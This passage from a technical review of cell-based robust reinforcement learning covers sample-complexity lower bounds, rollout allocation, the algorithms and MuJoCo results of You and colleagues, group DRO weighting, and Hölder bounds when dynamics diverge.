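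The experiments also include a case with seven parameters. The appendix gives a bin width of 0.01 but does not state whether the seven parameters share one joint table. A joint table would have $40^7$ entries, about 164 billion, while separate tables would have 280 in total. Separate tables seem much more likely, unless the program stores only the bins it has visited. But separate tables cannot record interactions, such as low friction harming only heavy robots. The result for seven parameters is therefore weak evidence that a coarse partition of a seven-dimensional set is accurate.

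*Quantification before Selection* also describes some parameters as "inactive", meaning they have little influence on how well the policy does. These parameters need only one interval each in a grid.

### Can any method avoid the exponential growth?

If we know nothing about the return except its Lipschitz constant, any method needs on the order of $(1/\varepsilon)^d$ test points, however it chooses them.

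Suppose a method measures a policy's return at $n$ points and finds the value 50 every time. If some parameter $q$ is further than $\varepsilon/L_J$ from all of these points, the return could fall toward $q$ at the steepest permitted slope and be more than $\varepsilon$ below 50 there, without changing any of the measurements. To rule this out, the balls of radius $\varepsilon/L_J$ around the measured points must cover all of $P$. Choosing the points adaptively does not help here, because identical measurements provide no information about where to measure next.

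Comparing volumes gives a minimum number of points. If $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions and $P$ is the unit cube, then

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{1}{V_d}\Big(\frac{L_J}{\varepsilon}\Big)^d .$$

For $\varepsilon=L_J/20$, which corresponds to $\delta=0.1$, the comparison with the cubes is as follows.

| Number of parameters | Minimum for any method | Grid of cubes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
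| 2 | 128 | 225 |
| 4 | about 32,400 | 160,000 |
| 7 | about 271 million | 10.5 billion |

With seven parameters, a better arrangement could reduce the number of points by at most a factor of about 39, and even that would leave 271 million, which is far too many.

Malherbe and Vayatis (2017), in *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions*, give a more general version that also covers random strategies. After $n$ exact evaluations of a function with Lipschitz constant $L$, the best possible method has a worst-case expected error between two constant multiples of $L\,n^{-1/d}$. Reaching error $\varepsilon$ therefore again takes on the order of $(L/\varepsilon)^d$ evaluations. Their lower constant for the unit cube is only $1/(16\sqrt d)$, which gives a minimum of less than one evaluation for seven parameters and $\varepsilon=L/20$. The theorem thus establishes the rate of growth but not the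 numbers in the table. They also prove that if the Lipschitz constant is unbounded, then for every method and every $n$ some function makes the error arbitrarily large, so a cell count gives no error guarantee without a bound on $L_J$.

Modi, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information*, prove a lower bound for a related learning problem. At the start of each episode, the agent sees a vector called the context, such as a patient's baseline measurements, which determines that episode's dynamics and rewards. The agent has to learn these dynamics. The one-step probabilities and rewards are Lipschitz functions of the context, where the distance between probabilities is twice the total variation.

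Modi and colleagues' algorithm, Cover-Rmax, covers the set of contexts with balls and treats all contexts in a ball as one decision process. The radius is the smaller of $\varepsilon/(8HL_p)$ and $\varepsilon/(8L_r)$, where $H$ is the episode length and $L_p$ and $L_r$ are the Lipschitz constants of the probabilities and rewards. The radius is proportional to the tolerance $\varepsilon$, as with the cells of $P$. If the cover has $N$ balls, the agent falls more than $\varepsilon$ short of optimal in at most order $N/\varepsilon^3$ episodes, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the episode length and the numbers of states and actions. No algorithm can guarantee fewer than order $N/\varepsilon^2$ such episodes, where the cover's radius is again proportional to $\varepsilon$. Since $N$ grows like $(1/\varepsilon)^d$ for $d$-dimensional contexts, Modi and colleagues conclude that exponential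 dependence on the dimension is unavoidable if smoothness is the only assumption.

The proof places a separate hard problem at each of many well-spaced contexts. In each problem, the agent must find the action with a slightly better than even chance of reaching a rewarding state. Between these contexts, this chance falls gradually towards one half, which keeps the whole family Lipschitz. The best actions at different contexts are unrelated, so the agent must solve every problem from scratch.

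The lower bound confirms the exponent, but it does not directly give the number of cells needed for a robust policy. The agent in Modi and colleagues' setting can use a different policy for each context, while a robust policy does not see $p$. On the other hand, a simulator can run any $p$ on request, but their agent has to take contexts as they come. The constants are also very loose. For long episodes, the balls in the lower bound have a radius of about 70,000 times $\varepsilon$, so the theorem describes behavior as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, not at any tolerance an engineer would use.

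All these results depend on functions that are extremely hard to optimise. Malherbe and Vayatis note that their hard cases are almost constant except for a spike, and are of little practical interest. If most of the return surface slopes clearly towards the worst environment, a method that refines cells only where the worst case may lie can do much better than the minimum in the table. High dimension can erode this advantage too. Serré, Beja-Battais and colleagues (2024) prove in *LIPO+* that a family of adaptive Lipschitz searches quickly comes to resemble purely random search as the dimension increases.

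Stronger assumptions can remove the exponential growth. Modi and colleagues also study the case where each context is a list of weights and the decision process is the corresponding weighted average of a few unknown base processes. Every episode then provides information about the same base processes, so the agent can learn from all contexts together and needs far less data. An engineer would need a reason to believe that physical parameters like friction affect the decision process in this way.

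### Sharing a limited number of rollouts

The counts so far assume exact returns, but in practice we estimate returns by averaging over rollouts (simulated episodes). Suppose we can run $B$ rollouts per policy, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the return between rollouts in the same environment. With $n$ cells, each gets $B/n$ rollouts, so its estimate has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{n/B}$. Using smaller cells therefore reduces the discretisation error but increases the sampling error in each cell.

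For the worst-case objective, a sensible compromise makes the two errors equal. On the unit cube $n$ is about $(\sqrt d/\delta)^d$, so we set

$$\frac{L_J\,\delta}{2}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{B/n}}=\frac{\sigma\,d^{d/4}}{\sqrt B\;\delta^{d/2}},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \delta=\Big(\frac{2\sigma\,d^{d/4}}{L_J\sqrt B}\Big)^{2/(d+2)} .$$

The best cell diameter and the resulting error are therefore both proportional to $B^{-1/(d+2)}$. Minimising the sum of the two errors instead of equating them changes only the constant. A rigorous bound on the largest error among $n$ estimates adds a factor that grows like $\sqrt{\log n}$, which barely affects the result.

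For example, take two parameters with $L_J=400$, $\sigma=100$ and $B=10{,}000$.

| Grid | Rollouts per cell | Discretisation error bound | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 100 | 28.3 | 10 |
| 17 × 17 | about 35 | 16.6 | 17 |
| 40 × 40 | about 6 | 7.1 | 40 |

The 17 × 17 grid is close to the best compromise. To halve both errors, we need a grid of about 34 × 34 and 16 times as many rollouts. The rate of $(1/\varepsilon)^d$ given by You and colleagues counts only cells. Each cell also needs a number of rollouts proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, so the total number of rollouts grows like $(1/\varepsilon)^{d+2}$. Halving the error therefore multiplies the number of rollouts by $2^{d+2}$, which is 8 with one parameter, 64 with four and 512 with seven.

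The average objective has no such trade-off. When all cells have equal probability, their individual errors mostly cancel, and the average over cells has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt B$ however many cells there are. The most accurate choice is then $B$ cells with one rollout each. Using one rollout per cell would be a mistake for CVaR or the rank-weighted objective, because a rollout can go badly by chance even in an easy environment. Sorting single rollouts therefore puts weight on unlucky episodes as well as on difficult parameters. For this reason, You et al. average several trajectories before sorting when their algorithm has to handle an unknown distribution $D$.

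That version has to learn the probabilities of the cells as well as the returns. It groups episodes with similar parameters into clusters and averages the returns in each. The main theorem gives a number of clusters of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ and a cluster size of order $1/\varepsilon^{2d+2}$, but the lemmas behind it prove the reverse. Small clusters are enough to estimate the returns, while estimating the probabilities requires a very large number of clusters. An engineer who followed the theorem would use too few clusters and make each one far larger than necessary. The total number of episodes, of order $1/\varepsilon^{2d+4}$, is the same either way.

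Much of this total comes from the proof's strict requirement that the probability of each of the $n$ cells be accurate to within $\varepsilon/n$. If the clusters had independent parameters, about $n/\varepsilon^2$ clusters would reduce the combined error of all the probabilities to order $\varepsilon$, and the total would be of order $1/\varepsilon^{d+4}$.

Noise also biases the worst-case score downwards. Each estimate $\hat J_j$ is correct on average, but the minimum is not:

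$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_j\hat J_j\big]\ \le\ \min_j\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat J_j\big]=\min_jJ(\pi,p_j) .$$

Suppose a policy has the same true return in each of 100 cells, the estimates have normally distributed errors, and each cell gets 100 rollouts whose returns have a standard deviation of $\sigma=100$. Each estimate has a standard error of 10, and the lowest of the 100 estimates is on average about 25 below the true return. Spreading the same 10,000 rollouts over 1,000 cells increases this bias to about 100.

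The bias is largest for policies with similar returns in many environments, and these are often the policies that robust training should find. Suppose policy A earns 50 in all 100 cells, and policy B earns 45 in one cell and 90 in the others, so A has the better worst case. If each estimate has a standard error of 10, the lowest estimate averages about 25 for A but about 45 for B, because noise rarely brings the estimates for B's other cells that low. An optimiser that relies on these estimates would therefore tend to select B.

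Fresh rollouts in the lowest-scoring cell remove this bias, since the new estimate does not depend on the bad luck that led to the cell's selection. The selected cell may not be the true worst one, so the new estimate may overstate the worst cell's score on average. The original minimum errs in the opposite direction on average, and a large gap between the two estimates suggests that the grid has too many cells for the available rollouts.

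## How is a policy trained on cells, and how well has it worked?

Training a policy on cells means turning the estimated returns into a score and changing the policy to raise it. Haoyi You and colleagues published one algorithm for this and another for users who do not know the distribution of the environment parameters. A different approach, borrowed from supervised learning, treats each cell as a group of training data and lets an adversary choose how much weight each group gets.

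### One iteration with four cells

The main algorithm of You and colleagues is distribution-based, meaning that the user has to supply the distribution $D$. As described earlier, the program first divides $P$ into cells of diameter at most $\delta$, picks any parameter $p_j$ in each cell as its representative and computes the cell probabilities $m_j$ under $D$. Training then repeats five steps:

1. Run the current policy at every representative and estimate its return $\hat J_j$ there.
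2. Sort the cells from the lowest return to the highest.
3. Lay the cell probabilities end to end on the interval from 0 to 1, in sorted order, and give each cell the integral of $W$ over its stretch.
4. Multiply each return by its weight and add up the products to get the score.
5. Update the policy to raise the score.

For example, suppose friction follows a normal distribution with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.1, truncated to the range used in the experiments, 0.5 to 1.1. Four cells of equal width then have probabilities of about 0.07, 0.43, 0.43 and 0.07. With $W(x)=2(1-x)$, the case $k=1$, a cell occupying ranks $a$ to $b$ has weight $(1-a)^2-(1-b)^2$. Suppose the policy does worst on slippery ground and second worst on very rough ground.

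| Friction | Estimated return | Probability | Ranks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.65 | 600 | 0.07 | 0–0.07 | 0.135 |
| 0.95–1.10 | 1200 | 0.07 | 0.07–0.14 | 0.125 |
| 0.65–0.80 | 1500 | 0.43 | 0.14–0.57 | 0.555 |
| 0.80–0.95 | 2000 | 0.43 | 0.57–1 | 0.185 |

The score is 1433, compared with a plain average of 1631. The slippery cell's weight in the score is almost twice its probability, and the best cell's weight is less than half its probability.

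For the update, You and colleagues allow any policy gradient method, which estimates from rollouts how the return would respond to a small change in each network weight. They use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far one update can move the policy's action probabilities. Their pseudocode passes only the score to this step. A gradient method needs more than that, and the natural reading is that it follows

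$$\sum_j w_j\,\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta,p_j),$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of cell $j$ and $\theta$ stands for the network weights. This is the gradient of the score as long as the sorted order does not change. When two cells swap places, their returns are equal at that moment and their combined weight stays the same, so the score has a kink there but no jump.

The weights determine which trades between environments raise the score. Suppose an update raises the return on slippery ground from 600 to 700 and lowers the return in the best cell from 2000 to 1900. At $k=1$ the score falls by 5, because the best cell is much more likely than the slippery one. At $k=21$ the slippery cell has 80 per cent of the weight and the best cell has almost none, so the same update raises the score by 80.

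The algorithm runs the same number of rollouts in every cell, however improbable the cell is. On a 10 × 10 grid of density and friction, with both distributions cut off at three standard deviations, a corner cell has a probability of about 0.00005 but gets 1 per cent of the rollouts. Even at $k=21$, its weight can't exceed 22 times its probability, or about 0.001. Moving most of those rollouts to cells with larger weights would reduce the noise in the gradient without increasing the total, as long as each cell keeps enough rollouts for the sorting.

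### What the theorems promise

The first theorem of You and colleagues has three assumptions: the dynamics and reward are continuous in the environment parameter, they are Lipschitz in the state and action, and one Lipschitz constant holds for every policy that occurs in training. Under these assumptions, for any tolerance $\varepsilon$ there is a cell diameter small enough for the trained policy to be $\varepsilon$-suboptimal, but the theorem gives no formula for that diameter. The second theorem also assumes that the dynamics and reward are Lipschitz in the parameter. With the corrections described earlier, the diameter can then be proportional to $\varepsilon$, and the work per iteration is at most of order $1/\varepsilon^d$.

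Both theorems also assume that the update procedure finds a policy within $\varepsilon/2$ of the best possible score on the cells, which PPO does not guarantee. They do not establish how many iterations training takes. The paper's introduction gives order $1/\varepsilon^d$ as the complexity of obtaining an $\varepsilon$-suboptimal policy, but the proof supports this only for a single iteration.

### When the parameter distribution is wrong

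A manufacturer rarely knows the exact distribution of friction over its customers' floors, so it may train with an estimate $D^e$ in place of $D$. In their third theorem, You and colleagues show that the best policy for $D^e$ is still $\varepsilon$-suboptimal for $D$ if the total variation distance between the two distributions is at most some $\kappa$ of order $\varepsilon^d$. With seven parameters, halving $\varepsilon$ would require an estimate 128 times as accurate.

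The exponent $d$ comes from only one part of the proof. The proof splits the score into two parts. One is $A$ times the worst-case return, where $A$ is the weight that $W$ places exactly at rank zero. The other contains the remaining weight.

The worst-case part uses a ball of radius $r$ around the worst environment. The ball's probability under $D$ is roughly the density there times the ball's volume, so it is proportional to $r^d$. If the total variation distance between $D^e$ and $D$ is less than this probability, $D^e$ also gives the ball some probability, and the worst return under $D^e$ is at most $L_Jr$ higher than under $D$. Since $r$ has to be proportional to $\varepsilon$, the permitted distance between $D^e$ and $D$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^d$. A better proof could not remove this exponent, because an estimate that gives no probability to this ball, but is otherwise accurate,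 has a total variation error of order $r^d$ and can overstate the worst return by order $r$.

The remaining weight requires only a $\kappa$ of order $\varepsilon$, and no other condition applies when $A=0$. The value of $A$ is zero for CVaR and for $W(x)=(k+1)(1-x)^k$ at every finite $k$. The $\varepsilon^d$ condition therefore applies to none of the scores in the experiments of You and colleagues, not even $k=21$.

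There is a short direct proof for these cases. Let $F(y)$ be the share of environments with a return of at most $y$. Changing $D$ to $D^e$ changes $F(y)$ by at most the total variation distance. Since $W$ never exceeds $W(0)$, the weight on returns below $y$ changes by at most $W(0)$ times that distance. Adding this up over all levels $y$ between the lowest and highest possible returns gives

$$|\mathcal{E}(\pi)-\mathcal{E}^e(\pi)|\le W(0)\,(J_{\max}-J_{\min})\,\mathrm{TV}(D,D^e).$$

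If returns lie between 0 and 3000 and the distributions are 0.01 apart, the score can be wrong by at most 30 for the average, 60 for $k=1$, 300 for the worst tenth and 660 for $k=21$. As with the grid error, the trained policy can score below the best policy by up to twice these amounts.

The algorithm uses $D$ only through the cell probabilities, so only the distance between the true and estimated cell probabilities matters. If the manufacturer estimates them by choosing $N$ floors at random and counting how many fall in each of $n$ cells, the average distance is at most $\tfrac12\sqrt{n/N}$. For 100 cells, this bound is 0.05 with 10,000 floors and 0.01 with 250,000. For the pure worst case, the probabilities don't matter as long as every cell stays on the list. An engineer who knows $P$ can ensure this by keeping every cell, including those with no observed floors.

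### Grouping episodes instead of dividing the space

The distribution-free algorithm of You and colleagues needs neither $D$ nor a partition. It groups every $n_2$ consecutive episodes into a cluster and averages their returns. After $n_1$ clusters, it sorts the averages and weights them as before, giving each cluster an equal share, $1/n_1$, of the ranks. Likely parameters appear in more clusters than unlikely ones, so the clusters reflect $D$ automatically. With four clusters and $W(x)=2(1-x)$, the weights from worst to best are 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16.

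The pseudocode includes a step for observing each episode's parameter, but no later step uses the observation. The method could therefore run on a real machine whose friction nobody can measure.

This works only if all episodes in a cluster have nearly the same parameter. You et al. assume that the parameter drifts slowly, as when a wet floor dries over the course of a day. Its total movement within a cluster must be at most proportional to $\varepsilon$. (The printed assumption has the constant $\upsilon$ in the denominator, but the proof uses it in the numerator.) The method fails in an ordinary simulator that draws a new parameter for every episode, because each cluster then mixes easy and hard environments. As clusters get larger, their averages all move closer to the overall mean, and the rank-weighted score turns into the plain average.

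They also assume that the parameter's starting value has less and less influence over time. Given the parameter's current value, its distribution $t$ clusters later must approach $D$ fast enough that the total variation distance between the two, summed over all $t$, is finite.

Under these assumptions, and again assuming a near-optimal update procedure, the fourth theorem guarantees an $\varepsilon$-suboptimal policy with a chosen probability, using on the order of $1/\varepsilon^{2d+4}$ episodes per iteration. The theorem appears to swap the number and size of the clusters given by the lemmas. Its inequality is also printed in the wrong direction, although the proof ends with the correct one.

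The stated number of episodes is too low even for this proof, because the two assumptions conflict. If the parameter can move only a distance of order $\varepsilon$ per cluster, crossing $P$ takes at least order $1/\varepsilon$ clusters. Until then, the distribution of later parameters is far from $D$. The sum of distances is therefore at least of order $1/\varepsilon$, but the proof treats it as a constant, even though the bound on the number of clusters depends on its square. Accounting for this growth raises the number of episodes to at least order $1/\varepsilon^{2d+6}$. With two parameters, halving $\varepsilon$ then multiplies the number of episodes by 1,024 instead of 256. If the parameter moves randomly rather than steadily, it takes longer to cross $P$ and even more episodes are needed.

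### Results on six simulated robots

You and colleagues tested both algorithms on six tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo: Reacher, Hopper, Half Cheetah, Humanoid, Ant and Walker 2d. Each task has two environment parameters. These are body size and body length for Reacher, and density and friction for the others. They used 100 cells for every task except Walker 2d, which had 256, and trained with six random seeds for up to 1,000 iterations. For testing, they drew 100 parameter pairs from normal distributions cut off at the ends of the ranges. (For Reacher's body length, the printed mean of 0.015 lies outside the range of 0.1 to 0.13 and is presumably a misprint for 0.115.)

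The four baselines were domain randomisation with uniform sampling, domain randomisation with normal sampling, EPOpt, and Monotonic Robust Policy Optimization (MRPO). EPOpt trains on the worst few trajectories, and MRPO builds on EPOpt and improves average and worst-case performance together. Each table entry gives the result for the distribution-based algorithm first and the best baseline second, with standard deviations over the seeds.

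| Task | Mean return | $k=1$ score | Worst 10% of trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 20.0 ± 1.1 / 19.3 ± 1.2 | 14.4 ± 0.9 / 12.6 ± 0.6 | 3.8 ± 0.9 / −0.1 ± 1.8 |
| Hopper | 2007 ± 379 / 1993 ± 159 | 1942 ± 349 / 1578 ± 334 | 824 ± 583 / 678 ± 641 |
| Half Cheetah | 2910 ± 135 / 2652 ± 125 | 3067 ± 169 / 2665 ± 148 | 2497 ± 405 / 2523 ± 196 |
| Humanoid | 105 ± 19 / 100 ± 7 | 96 ± 18 / 89 ± 6 | 35 ± 8 / 35 ± 6 |
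| Ant | 3393 ± 241 / 2475 ± 86 | 3212 ± 187 / 2307 ± 193 | 3132 ± 119 / 2192 ± 154 |
| Walker 2d | 1403 ± 235 / 1268 ± 548 | 1373 ± 567 / 1368 ± 519 | 624 ± 284 / 515 ± 419 |

The distribution-based algorithm has the higher average in 17 of the 18 comparisons and is slightly behind in the other, the worst tenth on Half Cheetah. Many of these leads could be chance, because there are only six seeds and the spreads are so large. Seven of the leads are more than three standard errors: all three on Ant, the mean and $k=1$ on Half Cheetah, and $k=1$ and the worst tenth on Reacher. The other ten are less than two standard errors.

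The distribution-free algorithm did a little worse overall. At $k=1$ it beat all four baselines on five tasks but scored 1268 on Walker 2d, below MRPO's 1368. Its worst-tenth results vary widely, such as 33 ± 45 on Humanoid. The appendix lists 100 blocks for this algorithm as well, but has no cluster size or information on whether the parameters drifted as the theory requires.

**Is the advantage due to robustness?** The results for $k=0$ suggest that much of the advantage does not come from robustness. At $k=0$ the distribution-based algorithm maximises the mean return under the normal distribution, as does domain randomisation with normal sampling, so the two should do equally well apart from the small discretisation error. Their scores are close on Reacher and Hopper, but the cell-based policy scores 2910 against 2420 on Half Cheetah, 105 against 72 on Humanoid and 3393 against 2475 on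 Ant. These gains must come from differences in training. On Ant, the worst tenth of trajectories is at most 14 per cent below the mean for every method, so there is little robustness to gain, yet the cell-based policy leads by about 900 on all three scores.

Several differences in training could explain the gains:

- The cell-based algorithm runs all cells equally often, so its batches cover the parameter range more evenly than random draws do.
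- It may have used more data. With at least one rollout per cell, 1,000 iterations take at least 100,000 episodes, or 256,000 for Walker 2d. The appendix lists 50,000 episodes for each baseline.
- You and colleagues chose learning rates for their own algorithms task by task, but list the same rate of 0.0005 for every baseline on every task.

The comparison with the robust baselines is also uneven. The cell-based algorithms were trained on the same normal distributions used for testing, while uniform domain randomisation, EPOpt and MRPO were trained on uniform distributions over the same ranges. Much of the training for those three methods therefore used extreme parameters that rarely occurred in the test. The only baseline trained on the test distributions was domain randomisation with normal sampling, which does not aim for robustness.

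The scores also show how far training was from the near-optimal optimiser in the theorems. A policy's $k=1$ score cannot exceed its mean return, because $k=1$ gives more weight to low returns. The Half Cheetah policies trained at $k=1$ have a $k=1$ score of 3067, so their mean return is at least 3067. The policies trained for the mean reached a mean of only 2910. Unless this is noise, training for the mean fell more than 150 short of the best achievable mean.

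MRPO's $k=1$ score is above its mean on Half Cheetah (2665 against a mean of 2652), Ant (2303 against 2295) and Walker 2d (1368 against 1268). The paper indicates that each baseline was trained once and then scored in different ways, but these results are impossible if the same policies were scored on the same test returns. Either the test environments differed between the tables or there is an error. On Walker 2d, the discrepancy of 100 is far larger than the distribution-based algorithm's lead of 5 over MRPO at $k=1$.

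The experiments support the claim that $k$ controls how cautious the policy is. On Half Cheetah, You and colleagues trained at $k=0$, 1, 5 and 21, sorted the test trajectories by return and divided them into ten equal groups. Each increase in $k$ helped the low-return groups more than the high-return groups. The team's algorithms also had better $k=1$ scores than the baselines in most of the 100 parameter sub-ranges plotted.

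None of the experiments varies the size of the cells, so they don't test the main theoretical result, which relates cell diameter to error. A 5 × 5 grid might have worked as well, or a 20 × 20 grid much better. The tests also provide little evidence about the true worst case, because the chance that any of the 100 test pairs falls in one of the four corner cells of a 10 × 10 grid is about 2 per cent. No independent replication or later work building on the method appears to have been published.

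### Adversarial weights over the cells

Instead of computing the weights from a sorted list, a program can learn them during training. This is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, which researchers developed for supervised learning, where the groups might be demographic groups in a data set. To apply it to robust control, we treat each cell as a group. An adversary holds a weight $q_j$ for each cell, starts with equal weights and moves them towards the cells where the policy does badly:

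$$q_j\leftarrow\frac{q_j\,e^{-\eta\hat J_j}}{\sum_i q_i\,e^{-\eta\hat J_i}},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta_\theta\sum_j q_j\,\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta,p_j).$$

The step sizes $\eta$ and $\eta_\theta$ control how fast the weights and the policy change, respectively. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) introduced this method of alternating gradient steps on the model with multiplicative updates to the weights, using losses instead of negative returns. In the version in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), each iteration draws one group at random, raises its weight according to its loss, rescales all the weights to sum to 1, and then trains on that group with a gradient step scaled by its new weight.

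In the example with four cells and $\eta = 0.001$, the weights start at 0.25 each. After one update, the cell with return 600 has a weight of 0.45 and the cell with return 2000 has 0.11. If the returns stayed the same for five updates, the worst cell would have 94 per cent of the weight. The adversary's weights therefore depend on how large the differences in return are and how long they have lasted, while the sorted weights depend only on the current order and the cell probabilities.

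Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, show how closely the two methods are related. They restrict the adversary to the reorderings of a fixed list of decreasing weights and mixtures of those reorderings, a set known as a permutahedron. The most harmful choice in this set gives the largest weight to the worst group, the next largest to the second worst, and so on. For cells of equal probability, these weights give exactly the rank-weighted score. The algorithm of You and colleagues therefore recomputes the adversary's best choice in every iteration, while group DRO approaches it gradually. For cells of unequal probability, the corresponding rule is that any subset of cells with total probability $u$ may receive a total weight of at most $\int_0^uW(x)\,dx$.

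Updating the weights gradually can also reduce the number of rollouts. Sorting requires an estimate for every cell in every iteration, whereas Soma and colleagues draw one group $j$ per step, with probabilities $q$, and update only that group's weight. They divide its observed loss by $q_j$ to compensate for rarely observing groups with small weights. For convex losses, the error after $T$ samples from $m$ groups is at most of order $\sqrt{(m\log m)/T}$, while the bound for the 2019 algorithm is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt m$. Soma and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better than order $\sqrt{m/T}$, and they give a variant that achieves this rate.

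The theorem doesn't apply to neural network policies, because their return is not a concave function of their weights. If its rates did hold for them, training on $n$ cells would take about $(n\log n)/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, only slightly more than the order $n/\varepsilon^2$ needed to score a single policy on all the cells to the same accuracy. Even then, weighting the cells cleverly would not stop the number of episodes from growing exponentially with the dimension $d$, because $n$ itself grows like $1/\varepsilon^d$.

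Multiplicative updates do not aim at the exact minimum. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026), which applies group DRO to training language models, points out that they replace it with a smoothed version. For returns on cells, this is

$$-\frac1\eta\,\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{-\eta J(\pi,p_j)}\Big),$$

where $\eta$ now stands for how sharply the smoothed objective focuses on the worst cells. Its value lies between the minimum over the representatives and that minimum plus $(\log n)/\eta$. The smoothing therefore overstates the worst case, as the grid does, and the two errors add up to at most $L_J\delta+(\log n)/\eta$. With 100 cells and $\eta=0.1$, the smoothing alone can contribute up to 46. Using smaller cells increases this part of the error, but only logarithmically.

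Corrado, Huang and Hanna (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling*, apply adversarial weights to simulated robots learning several tasks. They use the weights as sampling probabilities, so hard tasks get more episodes instead of a larger multiplier on the same number of episodes. They also pull the weights towards equality and set a minimum probability for each task. Without these limits, all the data could come from one task, and the estimates for the others would become very noisy. On the MetaWorld benchmarks of 10 and 50 robot-arm tasks, their method needed less data and had a higher worst-task return than existing ways of choosing tasks.

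Their adversary uses the gap between a target return and the current return, not the return itself. The same choice arises with cells. Suppose no policy can earn more than 600 on ice and the current policy earns 590, while on dry ground it earns 1200 out of a possible 2000. An adversary that uses returns puts most of the weight on ice, where the policy can gain at most 10, while one that uses gaps puts it on dry ground, where the policy could gain up to 800. Using gaps produces a policy that minimises the largest shortfall instead of maximising the lowest return, so the engineer has to decide which the application needs. If the target is the best achievable return for each parameter, the gap can change at up to twice the rate $L_J$, and the discretisation bound doubles to $2L_J\delta$.

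The target is hard to know in practice. Corrado and colleagues estimate it as the highest return observed so far, but they warn that this estimate is too low when training is stuck. The method would then treat a hard cell with persistently poor returns as solved and give it less weight. If a task has a clear measure of success, they start with the highest conceivable return as the target and lower it once the robot usually succeeds.

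They prove that the largest gap approaches its minimum at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds, assuming that the policy's total loss exceeds that of the best fixed policy by at most a constant times $\sqrt T$. Online gradient descent meets this condition for convex losses, but nobody has shown that it holds for neural network policies. Like the theorems of You and colleagues, the guarantee therefore assumes that policy training succeeds.

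When there are many groups, even finding the worst one takes a lot of computation. Liu, Iloglu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Chute Mapping*, trained a policy that assigns chutes to destinations in Amazon's sorting warehouses. They divided four years of package arrivals into 21 groups by week of the year and trained for the worst group. To avoid trying all 21 at every step, they trained a model to predict the worst group. In simulation, the number of packages that had to go round again fell by 80 per cent on average. The model predicts a worst group for each state and action, so the adversary can switch groups during an episode, which is closer to the rectangular model than to a single hidden parameter.

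In *Group Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Latent Variables*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2022) train a policy that maintains a belief about which group of tasks it is facing and updates that belief during the episode. An adversary distorts the belief, but it can shift probability only between groups, not between tasks within a group, so the resulting policies are less conservative.

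The same idea could be applied to the grid by drawing a fresh parameter from within the cell for each rollout, instead of always using one representative. The cell's score is then its average return, which is still within $L_J\delta$ of the return at any point in the cell. This prevents a policy from scoring well by performing well only at the representatives. However, a narrow region of failure inside a cell gets averaged with the good returns around it. None of these studies tried adversarial weights on cells of a continuous parameter range, so it is not known whether such weights would outperform sorting there.

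## What happens when the return is not Lipschitz in the parameter?

Every cell count so far assumes a finite return sensitivity $L_J$. Three common features of robot control can make $L_J$ infinite or too large to be useful: dynamics that drive nearby trajectories apart faster than discounting shrinks the difference, contact with hard objects, and episodes that end when the robot fails.

### Trajectories that separate faster than discounting

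The earlier derivation of $L_J$ diverges when $\gamma\alpha\ge1$ because it allows the difference in reward to grow without limit. But two rewards differ by at most the reward range $\rho$, which is enough to prove a weaker bound.

Suppose $\gamma\alpha>1$. For two parameters a distance $\delta$ apart, the gap between the states at step $t$ is at most $c\,\delta\,\alpha^t$, with $c=L_{Tp}/(\alpha-1)$. It changes the reward by at most $L_R\,c\,\delta\,\alpha^t$, where $L_R=L_{RS}+L_{RA}L_\pi$. Let $N$ be the time at which this reaches $\rho$:

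$$L_R\,c\,\delta\,\alpha^N=\rho,\qquad N=\frac{\log(\rho/(L_R\,c\,\delta))}{\log\alpha}.$$

Before $N$ we use the growing bound, and from $N$ onwards we use $\rho$:

$$\sum_{t<N}\gamma^tL_R\,c\,\delta\,\alpha^t\le\frac{\gamma\alpha}{\gamma\alpha-1}\,\rho\,\gamma^N,\qquad \sum_{t\ge N}\gamma^t\rho\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\rho\,\gamma^N .$$

Since $N$ grows like $\log(1/\delta)$, the factor $\gamma^N$ is a power of $\delta$. Adding the direct effect of the parameter on the reward gives

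$$|J(\pi,p)-J(\pi,p')|\le\frac{L_{Rp}\,\delta}{1-\gamma}+\rho\left[\frac{\gamma\alpha}{\gamma\alpha-1}+\frac1{1-\gamma}\right]\left(\frac{L_R\,c\,\delta}{\rho}\right)^{\kappa},\qquad \kappa=\frac{\log(1/\gamma)}{\log\alpha}.$$

A function is Hölder continuous with exponent $\kappa$ if it changes by at most a constant times $\delta^\kappa$ over a distance $\delta$. An exponent of 1 is the Lipschitz case, and smaller exponents allow steeper changes over short distances. For $\gamma=0.99$ and $\alpha=1.1$, $\kappa$ is about 0.105.

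An error of $\varepsilon$ now requires a cell diameter proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/\kappa}$, so the number of cells grows like $\varepsilon^{-d/\kappa}$, here roughly $\varepsilon^{-9.5d}$. Halving the error takes about 700 times as many cells with one parameter and about 500,000 times as many with two. But the deterioration is gradual. At $\alpha=1.02$, $\kappa$ is about 0.51 and the number of cells grows only like $\varepsilon^{-2d}$.

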